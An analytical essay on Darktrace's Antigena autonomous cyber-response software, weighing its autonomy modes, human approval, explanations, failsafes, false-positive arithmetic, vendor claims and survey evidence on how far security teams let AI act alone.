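Darktrace's security chief, Mike Beck, recalled in Investment Reports (2025) that early customers were sceptical of autonomous response because letting AI decide what to shut down "seemed too disruptive". Gustafsson told The Next Web in 2020 that the company had to take customers "on a journey" before they would trust algorithms to respond to attacks. Darktrace let them hand over control gradually and built an interface that showed the reasons for the software's proposed actions. By 2023 she was also arguing that people must be able to take control back.

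### Autonomy in stages

The most cautious setting was "Passive Mode", in which the software only reports what it would have done. Fier (2019), in *How Autonomous Response AI is Winning Automated Extortion*, describes a large American city that was using this mode when attackers obtained the city's address book and began emailing people in alphabetical order. Darktrace's software flagged the campaign at the letter A, while the city's other tools detected it at R. The case illustrates detection well, but Darktrace chose it and doesn't mention how many harmless emails the software would have stopped that week.

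In human confirmation mode, the security team approves each action, either on a computer or with one tap in a phone app. Darktrace's 2018 white paper presents this as a way to build confidence before moving to active mode. Customers could choose a different mode for each device, system or group of users, so a company might let Antigena act alone on the reception laptops but require approval before it acted on the finance director's. They could also restrict Antigena to external attacks, insider threats or breaches of company policy, or start with the office network and email and add cloud services later. Beck describes the current arrangement as a "dial" that starts at level one.

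Customers who turned the AI on only when they were out of the office gave it the most freedom when nobody could correct it. This made sense because an analyst might respond better than the software in the afternoon, but at 3am there was often nobody else to respond.

*Why AAA Washington Chose Autonomous Response* (Nichols, 2022) is an account by a security analyst at AAA Washington, an American motoring organisation. His team had no round-the-clock response and worried about an attack at 3am. It considered an outside monitoring service but chose Darktrace, and cautiously began in human confirmation mode. The software took about two weeks to learn the network. Nichols found its actions "extremely accurate" and says it never quarantined a device. He is a real customer with a plausible reason for buying, but Darktrace published his account, and he doesn't say how many actions the software proposed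 or how many were wrong. Confirmation mode also left the team without a response at 3am unless someone woke up and approved the action by phone.

### What waiting for approval costs

Human confirmation mode loses the speed that justifies the product. One-tap approval makes the action quicker, but somebody still has to see the proposal and decide. Until they do, Antigena only raises an alarm, which Gustafsson said was not enough.

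Heinemeyer (2019) makes this case in *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* with a ransomware attack on a Darktrace customer. A device downloaded a program from a server that no other device on the network had ever contacted. Antigena, in human confirmation mode, recommended blocking the connection, but nobody approved the block. The device then contacted more suspicious servers and made over 160,000 failed connections inside the network, apparently looking for other machines to attack. Antigena recommended stronger measures, but again nobody responded. The malware was inactive for four days, then became active again. A day later it tried to spread to 38 devices and put a malicious file on 28 of them. Eventually, at least 40 devices were encrypting files.

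Heinemeyer argues that active mode would have stopped the attack at the download. He may well be right, but the customer lost five days rather than a few seconds. Even on the day the malware spread, 40 minutes passed between Antigena's first recommendation and a more severe one. A security team that checked its alerts every morning could have stopped this attack. The case is therefore good evidence for autonomous response in organisations that don't reliably answer alerts, but it is weak evidence that people who do answer them are too slow.

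Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), an article about the company's annual survey, adds that confirmation increases analysts' mental workload and leaves gaps when they are overwhelmed or unavailable. Overwork can also make approval meaningless. In *Yesterday's Defences, Today's Attacker*, Holland, who directs cyber and AI security at the technology company Kainos, compares a tired analyst approving the seventeenth alert of a shift to a rubber stamp. Holland would rather authorise a small set of actions in advance, let software carry them out at machine speed, and block everything else by default. Active mode with narrow limits comes close to this.

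### Showing its working

Gustafsson told Computer Weekly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that people build trust through relationships and storytelling, and that AI needs to do the same by explaining its decisions in context (*Darktrace CEO Poppy Gustafsson on her AI Safety Summit goals*, 2023). Darktrace had hired a games designer "really early on" to show everything the software was doing visually, which she called "showing your working". The resulting Threat Visualizer lets users sort incidents by severity and replay them to see what led up to an alert.

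In human confirmation mode, the explanation has to help someone decide quickly. In active mode, they read it after the software has acted, and it can help them reverse a mistake or change a setting to prevent a repeat.

Gustafsson imagined a customer looking at the screen and concluding that "something unusual is happening". The customer also needs to know whether the activity is malicious. For example, an accountant might send an unusually large file to a new address late at night. The interface can accurately show that the size, address and time are unusual, but the accountant may be sending the year-end figures to a new auditor. A clear explanation helps only if the person reading it knows about the auditor or can find out. Darktrace's rivals, quoted by The Stack in 2021, objected that the system "only finds what is different, not malicious". They were selling a product too, but their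 objection describes anomaly detection correctly.

A polished explanation may also persuade people when it shouldn't. SANS instructors warn in Help Net Security's *The SOC’s visibility gap comes down to staffing* that an analyst who trusts confident, well-formatted output without the skill to question it becomes the weak point. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), about two-thirds of practitioners said an AI security tool had steered their team wrong at least once in the past year, and 9 percent said it had happened more than 20 times. The question covered all kinds of AI tools, so the figures don't measure Darktrace's interface specifically, and they don't show whether explanations help. Researchers could test that by giving analysts the same proposed actions with and without explanations and counting the correct approvals and refusals.

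In *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the survey behind Darktrace's article, 92 percent of security staff said they couldn't trust a defensive AI tool without understanding how it reaches its decisions. But 89 percent said they already had good visibility into AI's reasoning, while 74 percent were limiting its autonomy until explainability improved. If the same people answered the last two questions, at least 63 percent must have said both. So the games designer solved only part of the problem. Perhaps staff can see enough to review a decision but not enough to rely on it, or perhaps they are mostly afraid of disruption and cite explainability as a respectable reason to wait.

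### The human failsafe

Gustafsson told Computer Weekly that AI needs "a human failsafe mode", so that if the worst happened, a person could "take control and intervene". In the same interview, she said Darktrace's product was acting "entirely autonomously" to interrupt attacks.

These statements are compatible if the failsafe lets people stop or reverse an action after the software has taken it, but not if a person must approve the action first. Her wording fits intervention afterwards, since she spoke of AI reverting to a human if something went badly wrong, and of people stepping in "if they think they need to".

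Some of Antigena's actions also expire, which is a simpler failsafe. Darktrace describes a case from March 2017 in which a device connected to an outside host that no other device had contacted. The software blocked all the device's outgoing traffic for ten minutes to give the security team time to investigate. *Antigena Endpoint*, Darktrace's product sheet for the laptop version, also describes blocking connections "for a given length of time". If nobody responds to a mistaken ten-minute block, the device soon works again, whereas a real attack continues if nobody responds to a proposal in human confirmation mode. However, an attacker can carry on once the block expires unless the software acts again.

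A failsafe that relies on people is least reliable at night, when the case for autonomous response is strongest. Someone has to notice that something was blocked by mistake, realise that the security software did it, and have the authority to lift the block. Holland suggests asking whether an organisation could revoke a compromised AI agent's access everywhere within sixty seconds, and says most organisations fail at the first attempt. Customers of autonomous response could run a similar test by timing how long the night shift takes to undo a mistaken action.

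Gustafsson also warned that "we can't afford to entirely outsource our challenges to AI and lose our skills". This is a problem for her own product, because the better the software works, the less practice people get at the job they must take over when it fails. One respondent to the SANS survey said they treat AI as a "digital intern" and check its work for this reason. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, lists over-reliance and eroding analyst skills among the risks of AI in security teams.

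Darktrace argues that autonomy frees analysts for proactive work and the most critical incidents, which would presumably maintain their skills. This benefit depends on employers keeping their analysts. In a 2025 survey for the security company Exabeam, covered in Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners*, 37 percent of respondents reported workforce reductions tied to automation. A customer who shares Gustafsson's worry could leave some devices in human confirmation mode to give analysts practice, or hold regular drills with the software switched off.

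### How often the software would be wrong

Even very accurate software can make more mistakes than catches. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose it scores 10,000 devices every hour and wrongly acts on one score in 100,000:

10,000 devices × 24 hours = 240,000 scores a day

240,000 ÷ 100,000 = 2.4 wrong actions a day

Over a 30-day month, that makes 72 wrong actions. If the organisation suffers one real attack a month, that is 72 mistakes per attack, even though the software classifies 99.999 percent of harmless activity correctly. To make only one mistake per attack, it could be wrong only once in 7.2 million scores.

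Real mistakes would be less evenly spread. Thousands of laptops may all start behaving strangely in the same hour when a company installs new software on them.

In the same example, a customer who tried the software in human confirmation mode for two weeks would see about 34 wrong proposals and have a less than even chance of seeing a real attack. A quiet trial would therefore be good reason to believe that the software rarely disrupts work, but very weak evidence that it stops attackers.

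Human approval would not be a reliable filter either. With 72 mistakes for every real attack, an analyst who rejected every proposal would be right nearly 99 percent of the time but would also reject the one response that was needed. If the software were almost always right, the analyst would be tempted to approve everything, as in Holland's example.

### When reversing a mistake is enough

The harm from 72 mistakes depends on what the software does each time. If it blocks one connection for ten minutes, that adds up to 12 hours of lost connections a month across 10,000 devices, and many users wouldn't notice. If it cuts a whole machine off for four hours until somebody investigates, that adds up to 288 hours of lost work. Darktrace's preference for narrow actions is a sensible way to deal with false positives, and probably a better one than promising not to make any.

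It doesn't work everywhere, because lifting a block doesn't undo the delay it caused. A doctor might be unable to open a scan for ten minutes during an emergency, and a production line that stops when a controller loses its connection may take hours to restart.

Darktrace's industrial customers typically place Antigena at the border between the office and the plant, which avoids some of this. The white paper suggests letting office computers check stock levels at a power station only in their routine way, and a mistaken block there might only delay a report. The paper also suggests confining subcontractors to their normal behaviour around industrial equipment, which is riskier because a subcontractor called in for an urgent repair is likely to be doing something unusual.

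Attackers can also cause false positives on purpose. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, describes how someone could trigger automated containment so that it locks out an organisation's own users. He recommends safeguards based on each account's privileges, along with limits on the system as a whole. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, similarly warns that unmonitored automation can lock out legitimate users and do more damage than the suspected attack. The invented error rate above covers only accidental mistakes, so it can't be used to estimate how many wrong actions the system would take if someone were deliberately provoking them.

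Darktrace's recommendations now give people a larger role than "entirely autonomously" suggests. In a November 2026 post about Microsoft's security agents, Darktrace recommended that software act at once when its confidence is high, but limit or undo its actions when it isn't, and that people stay involved "when it matters". A hospital would want to decide in advance which situations matter enough to involve a person.

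### Darktrace's figures and its critics

Darktrace's 2018 white paper advertised a response within 2 seconds, 7 threats blocked every minute, and 10 hours a week saved per security analyst. Darktrace (2021) later told shareholders that its AI stopped ransomware within one second on average, and that Antigena stopped an attack somewhere in the world every minute. The company didn't explain how it measured any of these figures.

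The response times are believable, though they don't all match Darktrace's own cases. In a 2019 example from Fier, the software raised an alert nine seconds after encryption began and blocked the ransomware over the next few seconds. That is slower than advertised but still far faster than a person could respond.

The block counts are harder to interpret. Seven a minute is 10,080 a day, or about 1.4 for each of Darktrace's 7,000 deployments in 2018, and more per Antigena user if some customers hadn't bought it. Few organisations face a serious attack every day, so many of these "threats" were presumably minor incidents, policy breaches or false positives. By 2021 the figure was one "attack" a minute, or about one every four days for each of 5,900 customers. Antigena's activity is very unlikely to have fallen to a seventh of its earlier level while the company was growing so quickly, so Darktrace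 was probably counting something different.

In October 2021 the London broker Peel Hunt advised investors to sell Darktrace's shares, partly because of what it had heard from people using the product. According to Verdict, its analysts wrote that many "felt there was a gap between the promise and reality". The Stack, which saw the note, reported that many also considered the product a "glorified rule/pattern-based system". Citing the Economist, it added that Darktrace had spent 82 percent of its revenue on sales and marketing the previous year and 6 percent on research and development.

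Darktrace replied that Peel Hunt had looked only at its network product, and that customer satisfaction was "industry-leading". Jack Stockdale, Darktrace's technology chief, later dismissed the critics in City A.M.'s *Darling Darktrace’s shares plummet despite boosting revenue outlook* by pointing to 6,500 clients, 65 percent of whom said they would spend more. Gustafsson gave a similar answer in September 2022, when Darktrace had 7,400 clients.

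Satisfied customers are some evidence that the software doesn't constantly interrupt their work, since they could switch autonomous response off. But Peel Hunt complained that marketing drove the sales, and the number of sales can't show whether that's true. Peel Hunt's evidence is also limited, because it was valuing a company's shares and referred to "many" customers without giving a failure rate.

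The Stack advised buyers of endpoint security products to start with MITRE Engenuity's tests, which check whether products can identify attacks that imitate those of known criminal groups. A test of autonomous response would also have to expose the software to harmless but unusual activity and record what it wrongly blocked and for how long, because otherwise software that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

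### How many organisations let AI act alone

In Darktrace's 2026 survey, 14 percent of security professionals said that AI in their organisation could take some action against threats without approval. Another 70 percent said it could act only with approval, and 13 percent said it only made recommendations. Darktrace also writes that 86 percent don't allow even small actions without human oversight, but that figure is everyone outside the 14 percent, including 1 percent who weren't sure. Among threat analysts, 9 percent reported independent action, compared with 18 percent of chief information security officers. Darktrace suspects that the executives overestimate how advanced their organisations are.

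Darktrace can use the low figure to argue that customers are too cautious, but the figure doesn't fit well with Beck's account of clients moving from disbelief to expecting AI to act. Clients' boards may expect AI to act even though their companies haven't switched it on.

Other surveys paid for by security companies found similar caution. In Exabeam's 2025 survey of 1,000 professionals, 29 percent of teams trusted AI to act on its own, but only 10 percent of analysts did. Frontier Enterprise's *Only 1 in 10 security leaders trust AI for mission-critical tasks* reports that 11 percent of the 2,058 security leaders Splunk surveyed in late 2024 trusted AI completely for mission-critical tasks.

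Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026) looks like an exception. Torq, which sells security automation, surveyed more than 450 leaders and found 72 percent comfortable with fully autonomous AI for incidents of medium severity and below, though the figure measures comfort rather than use. The restriction is reasonable, since a mistake over a minor incident should do less harm. But it also means that leaders are most willing to give up approval where Gustafsson's argument from speed is weakest, because her best case for acting at once is ransomware spreading through a network, which is more severe than that.

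In the SANS survey, which had 536 responses and was sponsored by Backslash Security, practitioners had the most confidence in unreviewed AI decisions for classifying threats, at 49 percent. The figure was 37 percent for incident response and 29 percent for behavioural anomaly detection, the method Darktrace relies on, which ranked lowest of the six tasks listed. Few of their organisations were collecting evidence that might change their minds. Only 25 percent tracked the share of real threats their AI caught, and 17 percent formally tracked its false-positive rate.
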